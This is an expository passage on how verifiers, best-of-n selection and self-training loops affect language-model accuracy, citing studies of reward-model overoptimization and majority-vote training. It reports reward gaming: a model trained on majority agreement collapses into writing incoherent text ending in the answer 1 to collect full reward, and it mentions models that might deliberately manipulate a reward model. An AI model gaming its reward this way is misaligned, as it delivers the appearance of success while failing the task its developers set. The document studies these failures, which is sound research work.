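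DeepSeek's generator was a less controlled case because it wrote proofs, and approved flawed ones, before it had any training in assessing them. Experimenters could still tell when a model's verdict on a fact or a proof was wrong. They often can't do this for an essay or a research plan, so they have to use a stand-in for the ground truth (Section 1). As with flawed tests, a verifier that shares the stand-in's mistakes will look better than one that avoids them.

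## Choosing the best of many sampled answers

A verifier that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones can improve a generator's results without further training. The usual method is *best-of-n*, in which the generator answers the same question *n* times, the verifier scores each answer, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the user can pick one of the accepted answers at random.

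In rejection sampling (Section 1), the generator instead produces one answer at a time and stops when the verifier accepts one. *Majority voting* needs no verifier, because the user keeps the final answer that appears most often. It works when a generator's errors differ from one another. Given enough samples, a correct answer that comes up only 20% of the time will win the vote if each particular wrong answer is rarer. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it is little use for proofs or essays.

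Best-of-*n* fails if none of the *n* answers is correct or if the verifier picks a wrong answer over a correct one. *Coverage*, the chance that at least one answer is correct, grows with *n*. The accuracy of the chosen answer cannot exceed coverage and is often far below it.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. On one problem, a generator is right 20% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Coverage with ten answers, the chance that at least one is correct, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Out of every 100 answers, though, the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 18 of the 26 accepted answers are correct, so sampling until the verifier accepts one gives a correct answer 69% of the time.

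On a harder problem the generator might be right only 1% of the time. Out of every 1,000 answers, the same verifier accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct about 8% of the time.

When the user draws a fixed number of answers, the verifier may reject them all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the exact chance of ending up with a correct answer when the user picks at random among the accepted ones:

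chance = precision × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ),

where *q* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. On the easier problem, *q* is 26% and precision (Section 1) is 69%. The table applies the formula to both problems.

| Answers sampled | Coverage, easier problem | Chosen answer correct, easier problem | Coverage, harder problem | Chosen answer correct, harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
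| 3 | 49% | 41% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 69% | 26% | 8.1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% | 63% | 8.3% |

With more samples, coverage approaches 100%, but the accuracy of the chosen answer levels off at the verifier's precision. Only a better generator or a better verifier can raise that limit. If the verifier accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the limit on the harder problem would rise from 8% to 48%.

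With a single answer, the verifier slightly lowers accuracy, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to choose. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues when its one attempt was submitted unchecked, and 25.1% when it was submitted only if a verifier approved.

### Coverage grows faster than accuracy

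In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models on grade-school math problems, had each model write 100 solutions to every training problem, and trained a second model to predict which solutions reached the right final answer. On new problems, this verifier ranked 100 solutions to each, and its top choice counted as the answer. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

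A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than checking each solution thoroughly.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) extended the sampling to 10,000 answers per problem. On 128 competition math problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

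Some of that coverage may come from lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the competition problems on a single attempt but reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts. It probably didn't work out solutions to all the problems it covered, since many of the answers are short numbers that a model can hit by chance. On grade-school problems, however, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct with correct final answers and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90%, so a verifier would have had real differences in reasoning to detect there.

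In the programming experiments, a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. The same tests were used to select an attempt and to judge whether it was correct, so the 56% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one attempt was correct. A developer without those tests would need another way to find the working attempt.

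Coverage is also hard to predict from average accuracy. Iyengar reanalysed the samples from *Large Language Monkeys* and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% on competition problems. Based on the measured success rates for individual problems, ten attempts would give 61% coverage, compared with 96% if every problem were equally hard. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

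For a similar reason, adding a second generator helps less than one might expect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems. Sampling from both raised accuracy by 1.6 points in Iyengar's test, but would have raised it by about 5 if their failures had been unrelated.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far repeated sampling is limited by wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They had models write solutions to short programming tasks from two benchmarks, at least 200 per task on one and 50 on the other. They used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as ground truth. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but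 it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often than stronger models'. A weak model cannot catch up by making more attempts if its accepted solutions are right less often than a strong model's first attempt. For this reason, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect.

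Stroebl and colleagues also found that later accepted solutions were less reliable than earlier ones. This can happen across many problems because the easy ones get an accepted answer early, leaving mostly hard ones. It should not happen on a single problem, where each attempt has the same chance of being right. Suppose half of a dataset's problems are like the easier invented problem above and half like the harder one. Answers the verifier accepts on the first attempt would be right 51% of the time, and those it accepts on the eleventh 25% of the time.

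More attempts can therefore do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1, gave each accepted wrong solution a penalty, and counted a task without an accepted solution as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined, even though they ignored the cost of computation. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. When the penalty was low, the best number of attempts was often much higher for some model families than for others, and they could not explain why.

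In the invented example, 69% of accepted answers are correct on the easier problem, so a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer gives an expected value of 0.69 − 4 × 0.31, or about −0.5. The same procedure may be useful for suggesting code that a programmer will review but harmful when the code is used without review.

Iyengar repeated the comparison of models and called the result a replication, but found the opposite trend. On the first benchmark, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests (the false positive rate) rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had measured a different rate, the share of accepted programs that were wrong.

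A strong model's errors can be harder to catch than a weak model's even when a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. If the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer errors. Zhou and colleagues also found that a strong model's errors are harder to catch for verifiers that write out their reasoning (Section 2).

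A verifier that gives scores, unlike a fixed test, can have a separate pass threshold for each generator. With a fixed score threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong math answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. The reward models had given higher scores to all of the stronger model's answers, both correct and wrong.

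### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to close the gap between coverage and selection with Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges with up to 72 billion parameters. These verifiers vary widely in accuracy, so the poor ones would make a plain average less reliable. Weaver instead gives more weight to the verifiers it estimates to be more accurate.

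Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy using almost no labelled answers. It turns each verifier's score into a vote for or against an answer and records how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If their mistakes are independent, their rate of agreement depends only on how accurate each one is and on the overall share of correct answers. Weaver roughly estimates that share from five to ten labelled questions, then finds the accuracies that best fit all the agreement rates together. When two verifiers make the same mistakes, the independence assumption fails, and Weaver overestimates their accuracy because they agree often.

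In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B gave 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers on competition math (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), along with the average over all four benchmarks.

| Method | Competition math | Science questions | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
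| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Single reward model, ranked best on a public test | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver came within 4.2 points of coverage, compared with 19.7 for majority voting. It also slightly outscored o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that averaged 86.7% with one answer. Self-verification, in which the model judges its own answers, didn't help, scoring within a point of the first answer on every benchmark.

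These are large gains for verifiers that individually achieve so little, but they may not carry over to other settings. Weaver struggled on AIMO 2024, a set of much harder math problems, because so few of the sampled answers were correct. Iyengar reanalysed scores that the Weaver team had published for answers from a slightly older Llama model. On competition math, the top-scored answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time. On 646 GPQA science questions it was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for picking at random among the answers that a single judge accepted. The generator and questions differ from those in the table, so this does not contradict the reported 72.1%, but it gives reason to doubt that the science result generalizes.

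Running 33 verifiers on every answer also takes a lot of computation, about 35 quintillion arithmetic operations for 100 answers to one question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's scores, which cut this to about 1 quintillion operations and kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance.

### Spending more computation on verification

Asking the same verifiers repeatedly and taking a majority vote is cheaper than adding more verifiers. This helps when a verifier's mistakes vary from one try to the next. But if most verifiers find a wrong answer convincing, a majority vote is more likely to accept it than a single verifier is.

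According to Iyengar, repeated checking raises the limit on accuracy exactly when it raises *T*/*F*, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate (Section 1). Iyengar tested this with eight language models judging answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict of nine such calls.

On competition math, nine calls raised *T* from 93.1% to 95.5% and *F* from 50.7% to 53.4%, so *T*/*F* fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. The accuracy of the chosen answers changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the mistake. On the science questions, *T* rose by 7% and *F* fell by a quarter. Nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

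The extra judge calls also use computation that could go toward generating more answers. When Iyengar assumed that each call used as much computation as a new answer, nine calls were never the best choice overall, though several calls beat one on the science questions. Iyengar recommends first labelling answers to a sample of problems, then using the measured rates to decide how many answers to draw and how often to check them. On new problems, this came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The advantage depends on having labelled problems that resemble the later ones.

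Other recent methods change how the verifier uses the extra computation. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* combines its finer marks, repeated evaluation and separate criteria (Section 2) with a method that ranks candidates in fewer comparisons, and claims the best results so far on coding, robotics and medical benchmarks. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, several agents break a task into claims, run checks on them and audit the checks. The paper reports higher best-of-n accuracy than the previous best method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Running checks adds new evidence instead of another opinion on the same text, which should help most with the errors that many judges share.

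*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) notes that a verifier may find a failing case or an unsupported step, but best-of-n discards this information after ranking the answers. Its method gives the findings to the model, which writes more candidates, and then ranks the old and new candidates together. This can improve the choice and also raise coverage, which re-ranking alone cannot do. As with self-correction (Section 2), a verifier that reports nonexistent flaws could lead the model to write worse candidates. However, the original answers stay in the set, so a worse candidate does harm only if the verifier prefers it.

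### How selection finds a verifier's mistakes

In the worked example, more samples never lower the accuracy of the chosen answer. Iyengar's formula guarantees this when the user picks at random among accepted answers to a single problem. The guarantee doesn't hold when the user takes the highest-scoring answer, because the more answers the verifier scores, the more likely it is to badly overrate a flawed one.

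Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and the verifier scores every correct answer above every ordinary wrong one. But one answer in 1,000 is a rare kind of wrong answer that scores higher than any correct one. With 10 samples, the chosen answer is correct 88% of the time, and with 25 it is correct 97% of the time. With 100 samples this falls to 90%, with 1,000 to 37%, and with 10,000 to almost zero. Only one wrong answer in 800 is of the rare kind, so a test of the verifier on a few hundred wrong answers could easily miss it.

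Cobbe and colleagues saw such a decline in 2021. The accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter system rose as the verifier chose from more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Large samples helped more when they took a vote on the final answer among several top-ranked solutions. The best number to include was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. With voting, a wrong solution that happens to score highly wins only if other top-ranked solutions have the same answer.

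Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then used each small model to choose the best of *n* answers and recorded the score that the large model gave to the chosen answer.

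The true score first rose with *n* and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in true score with the formula

gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the answers from what the generator would usually write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because *d* grows slowly with *n*, from about 1.9 at 100 answers to 2.4 at 1,000, the gain also declines slowly after its peak. If the gain peaked at 100 answers, then under the formula it would be 8% lower at 1,000 answers and 44% lower at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000.

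Larger reward models trained on more comparisons held up better. Using a larger generator barely changed how much the small model overrated the chosen answers.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons the true score falls behind the measured one. A reward model's score contains some random error, so picking the answer with the highest score partly selects for errors that raise the score. Under simple assumptions about that error, this makes the true score rise more slowly than the measured one but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

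The ground truth was itself a model, with the same architecture as the reward models under test. It may share errors with them, and this set-up would not count those errors. It also leaves out any mismatch between what human judges mark as better and what they want.

Later studies have not always found a decline. The accuracy of the selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried levelled off from around 100 answers up to 10,000, and the gap between Weaver and coverage kept shrinking as Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled up to 1,024. Weaver may be less prone to a decline because a wrong answer needs high scores from several verifiers. Iyengar's analysis gives a more general reason for the mixed results. As *n* grows, the accuracy of the top-scored answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the verifier's overall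 precision, so average accuracy is not enough to predict how a verifier will perform with thousands of candidates.

None of these generators tried to exploit the verifier when sampling answers. Gao and colleagues thought their formula might break down for a model that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, but believed their 2022 models were too weak to do so.

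## Training a model on its own verdicts

Best-of-*n* doesn't change the generator, so every new question requires many answers. Training can instead build the gain into the generator. A model generates several answers to each question in a large set, a verifier scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring answers. The updated model then answers the questions again, and the process repeats.

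Developers update the model in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they discard the low-scoring answers and train the model to reproduce the rest. In reinforcement learning, they use the score as a reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The source of the scores matters more than the type of update. Reasoning post-training (Section 3) scores answers against the ground truth, so every round can add information that the model did not have. A loop without ground truth relies on the model's own verdicts, or on how often its answers agree with each other. Such a loop could in principle run on problems that nobody has solved, but nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes.

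### What one round can gain

Song and colleagues identify three conditions for a round to improve the model. The model's answers to a question must vary, because filtering can't improve a set of identical answers. The verifier must be informative, which for yes-or-no verdicts means that *T* exceeds *F* (Section 1). The update must be faithful, so that the new model is about as accurate as the answers it trained on.

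These conditions lead to a simple bound. Let ε be the largest difference in accuracy between the updated model and the filtered answers. Then

accuracy after the round − accuracy before ≥ gap − ε.

Filtering raises accuracy by the gap, and the update then lowers it by at most ε. For example, the hypothetical generator from Section 1 is right 60% of the time, and filtering raises this to 80%. If the update lowers accuracy by at most 5 points, the new model is right at least 75% of the time.

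The update can also produce gains unrelated to judgement. After one round on grade-school math, the Qwen-1.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were more accurate than the answers they had trained on. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to formatting, since the models had learned to put the final answer where the scoring program looked for it. This gain would look like self-improvement if a study reported only accuracy before and after training, so they recommend measuring the generation-verification gap separately.

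A larger gap raises the bound, and combining verdicts from the same model is an easy way to enlarge the gap. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.5 points when it kept only answers with a high probability of "Correct", 4.0 when it kept only those that passed a written yes-or-no check, and 9.0 when it kept only those that passed both tests.

### Sharpening

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about whatever the data describe. Training a model on its own verdicts, without ground truth, therefore can't give it new information about the right answers.

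Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation they call *sharpening* in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. (This is not the Huang of the self-correction study in Section 2.) They suggest that a model may score good answers highly yet rarely produce them. Training shifts probability toward the answers the model already scores highly, so it can produce them without a long search, though it gains no new knowledge.

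Their theory uses a simple score, the probability the model gives to a whole answer. Calculating that probability for a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Since" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "Since", it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each full answer has a probability of 6%. After "Let", it writes the same continuation nine times out of ten, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next word starts with "Since" and ends up with one of the 6% answers.

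Huang and colleagues prove that picking the most likely word at each step always finds the most probable answer once that answer has more than half of the total probability, so training only has to raise it past one half. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples training needs grows in proportion to one divided by the probability of the best-scoring answer. If the model produces that answer once in 1,000 attempts, training has to draw on the order of 1,000 answers per question. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement in theory, but only under further assumptions about the model.

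Sampling up to 50 answers and keeping the most probable one beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task tested, though it did not always beat picking the most likely word at each step. Fine-tuning two small models on the selected answers, in four combinations of model and task that had looked promising, raised accuracy by between 1.8% and 19.2% relative to the original model picking its most likely word each time. These figures come from the best point in each training run, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

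Selecting from more answers sometimes reduced accuracy. For weak models, an answer's probability was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Each extra word also lowers an answer's probability, so selecting by probability can favour short answers that skip the reasoning.

If sharpening is the right explanation, the gap should close as training goes on, because filtering by score changes little once a model nearly always produces its best-scoring answer. Its accuracy then depends on how often that answer is correct.

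### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Song and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, using grade-school math problems and written yes-or-no verdicts. In each round, the current model both answered the problems and judged the answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in large models as in small ones. This took four rounds on the harder competition problems. Larger models' advantage in a single round (Section 3) therefore did not keep the loop going longer.

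The gap can shrink because the model has improved and has few errors left. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *T*/*F* (Section 1). If that ratio stayed constant, the 60% generator from that section would reach 80%, 91% and 97% accuracy in three rounds, and the gap would fall from 20 points to 11 and then 5. But on the competition problems, accuracy was still below 50% when the gap closed, so the models still made many errors that filtering by their own verdicts could no longer remove.

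The number of different answers helps explain this. Song and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per question after each round and measured coverage. Coverage rose from round to round when they sampled few answers but fell when they sampled many, so the models had lost correct answers that they used to produce occasionally. The verifier probably rejects some rare correct answers, and training then makes them rarer.

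An invented example with two questions shows how average accuracy can rise while this happens. On question A, the generator starts at 60% accuracy, and the verifier accepts correct answers 8/3 times as often as wrong ones. On question B, the generator starts at 10% accuracy, and the verifier accepts correct answers half as often as wrong ones because it often misses a common mistake. These ratios stay the same for three rounds, and after each update the generator's answers exactly match the distribution of the accepted answers.

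| | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on question A | 60% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy on question B | 10% | 1.4% |
| Average accuracy | 35% | 49% |
| Average gain from filtering once more | 7.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Average coverage with 20 answers | 94% | 62% |

Training pushes the model toward answering each question always correctly or always incorrectly, and in either case filtering its answers barely changes accuracy. The gap closes with average accuracy near 50%, and the model almost never answers question B correctly.

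Two control experiments support this account. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop for the 7-billion-parameter model but used ground truth to filter the answers, coverage no longer fell, since wrong answers never entered the training data. Coverage still fell when the 72-billion-parameter model served as the verifier in every round, because the loop reinforces a verifier's mistakes even when it makes fewer of them.

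The way the model gives its verdicts also affects how soon the loop stalls. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" gave the 7-billion-parameter model a larger gap at first than written verdicts did, but the gap vanished after one round. Song and colleagues found that filtering by probability raises or lowers accuracy on individual questions much more, so one round pushes accuracy on many questions close to 0% or 100%. Written verdicts improve accuracy slightly on most questions, which leaves room for improvement in the next round.

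### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A model can also train on its own answers without judging them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model write 32 answers to each problem. Answers that matched the most common one received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer is, so it can substitute for the ground truth. They compared this with the same training using the true answers instead.

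The model was trained on three sets of math problems and tested on recent competition problems from outside those sets. At its best, training on the majority answer roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each training set. With two of the sets, this matched training on true answers. With the third, DAPO, a hard collection of 17,398 competition problems, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that true answers gave.

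On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers continued to improve the model. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By step 1,200 the model was writing incoherent text followed by the final answer 1, whatever the problem. When all 32 answers are 1, they all match the majority and earn the full reward. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets with longer training, and on DAPO with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model.

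The same flaw can do damage well before a collapse. Suppose 12 of 32 answers to a problem are 41, 8 are the correct 40, and the other 12 are all different. Training rewards 41 and makes it more common, so the next vote is even more likely to choose it. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that hard problems lead to a collapse sooner because the model can make its answers agree more easily than it can learn to solve the problems. Best-of-*n* can also favour answers that a verifier overrates (Section 5), but only training changes the generator, which can then produce answers that the original model would almost never have written.

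Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Stopping early.* Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers showed when to stop. They used 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems. This brings a little ground truth back into the loop.
- *Fixing the labels.* They took the majority answers from the original model once and used these throughout training. Training was then stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes.
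- *Using easier problems.* They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model did best, or on which its answers agreed most. The second selection needs no ground truth. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it came close to that of training on true answers to the whole of DAPO.

The success of the fixed labels fits the sharpening account. If the updated models had learned to recognise answers that the original model couldn't, their votes should have been better training labels than the original model's. This suggests that the original model's votes already contained most of the information the loop could use.

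Developers can also use the method on the problems they want solved, since it needs no known answers. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on unlabelled test problems and then took a majority vote among its answers. This vote did somewhat better than a majority vote by the original model, and accuracy did not collapse. With only 30 problems in one of the tests, the model soon settled on a single answer to almost every problem and could then learn nothing more from the reward.

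### Using verdicts where the vote is unreliable

Training can also combine voting and judging. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters without ground truth. They measured the model's confidence on each problem as the share of its answers that matched the majority answer. They then compared the majority answer with the one the model chose when it judged the candidates itself.

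At low confidence, the model's own verdicts picked the right answer more often than the vote did, by more than 5 points in the best case. At medium confidence, the two were about equally accurate. At high confidence, the vote was already reliable, so verdicts added nothing. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gain very little from judging their own answers (Section 3). An average over all problems could hide an advantage that exists only on the uncertain ones, but the two studies measured different things.

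Li and colleagues built the pattern into their training loop. On low-confidence problems, the model's verdicts determine the label, and the loop skips the problem if no candidate passes. On medium- and high-confidence problems, the majority answer is the label. The model also practises judging on the high-confidence problems, because their labels are nearly always right. This practice is meant to improve its verdicts on the uncertain problems.

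In an earlier experiment without ground truth, the lengths of the model's answers became much more uniform before coverage fell. Their standard deviation shrank to between 400 and 650 words or word fragments, compared with 800 to 1,500 when training used true answers. To keep the answers varied, the new loop also gives a small bonus to answers of unusual length on high-confidence problems, as long as they match the majority.

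Li and colleagues report average gains across six benchmarks of 9.8 points in accuracy, and 18.7 points in coverage with 16 answers, over an earlier method that trains on majority answers alone. The larger gain in coverage suggests that the loop reduces the loss of rare correct answers that Song and colleagues saw. Li and colleagues also report that their method beats training on true answers by 5.0 points in the best case. Length is a rough measure of variety, since a model can lengthen a solution without changing its method.

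### Training with an answer key

Chen and colleagues asked whether training a model to answer also improves its judging, and whether training it to judge improves its answering. Using ground truth, they rewarded one version of each model for correct answers and another only for correct verdicts on its own answers. Half of the answers in each judging batch were correct, so a model couldn't earn a high reward by always giving the same verdict.

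All the models then judged the DeepSeek solutions from Section 3. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | After training to answer | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer does not bring a matching improvement in judging. Results from the two smaller models support this. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, training to answer improved judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. They tested no larger models, so the asymmetry may be limited to small ones.

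The figures are also plain judging accuracy, which depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions (Section 1). Some of the smallest model's 16.7-point gain could therefore come from accepting a different share of solutions rather than from getting better at telling right from wrong.

More surprisingly, training only to judge also taught the models to answer. Averaged over six math benchmarks, the judge-trained models answered 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems correctly, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the answer-trained models. The comparison means less for the smallest model, because training to answer barely helped it. Its majority vote on one set of competition problems was right 52.2% of the time before either kind of training, 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to judge.

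The judge-trained models also wrote much shorter solutions, averaging about a quarter of the length of the answer-trained model's at 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models re-check their work only when something looks wrong. In a separate test, they had models continue partial solutions that contained planted mistakes, and the judge-trained model recovered more often than the answer-trained one. The answer-trained model's solutions may also have grown longer during training, which could explain part of the difference in length.

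Training to judge also made the smallest model's verdicts more useful for choosing among its answers. The researchers added its verdicts to a majority vote over 32 answers on four benchmarks. This changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.2 points after the model was trained to answer, and by between 0 and +3.4 points after it was trained to judge. The largest gain amounts to one extra problem solved on a 30-problem test.

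Developers can train a model both to answer and to judge answers. Chen and colleagues added a phase of judging practice after every few steps of training to answer. Average accuracy was 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which is 0.9 to 2.5 points above training to answer alone. Mixing both rewards into every step worked less well and lowered the accuracy of the largest model. Singh and colleagues report a similar benefit from training a model to answer and to compare pairs of its own answers. Their method beat both training to answer alone and joint training in which the model judged one answer at a time. DeepSeek's proof-writing model (Section 4) also learned both skills.

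Training a model to judge this way still requires ground truth, because an answer key is needed to determine which verdicts are right. A trained judge could be useful on problems without a key if its skill carries over to them. There is some evidence that it does, since the models became more accurate at judging another model's solutions after practising on their own. But both sets of solutions were to math problems with short final answers, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends to larger models or to other tasks, such as planning.

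## How reliably people check what models produce

Training a model to judge answers requires an answer key, and most tasks don't have one. Nobody can look up whether a summary leaves out something important, whether a change to a program is worth keeping, or whether a research paper answers its question. A person has to decide, and like any other verifier, that person has a true positive rate and a false positive rate.

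Developers rely heavily on such verdicts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a reward model (Section 2) to predict the ratings. They then train the original model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, justify the method by saying that people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate an answer than to write an ideal one.

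Checking may be faster than producing, or easier in the sense that people make fewer mistakes at it, and either can be true without the other. A reviewer who approves everything within seconds is fast but catches no errors. Accuracy also depends on time, so a false positive rate for people means little unless we know how much time they had.

### Model critics as help for people

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model could help people find flaws in summaries. Paid labelers received a text of at most a few thousand words, a request such as "summarize the story's setting", and a summary, and wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Some of them also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. They had no time limit, but the task took about ten minutes at most.

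Summaries have no answer key, so the researchers asked some labelers to write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record what the flaw was. Other labelers, who had no time limit, found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms.

The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the help did not make the labelers much less careful about what they objected to. But the labelers wrote more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones rose too. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The labelers also took slightly longer with help because they had more to write.

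McAleese and colleagues, who like Saunders's group worked at OpenAI, applied the test to computer code. Their reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and look things up. For ground truth, other contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described each bug. A second set of programs contained bugs that a rater had already noticed in ordinary work.

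McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write criticisms of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. This is strong evidence, because the contractors had tried to insert only bugs that a model critic missed at least once in three attempts, which if anything made the bugs harder for models than for people. The researchers attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models.

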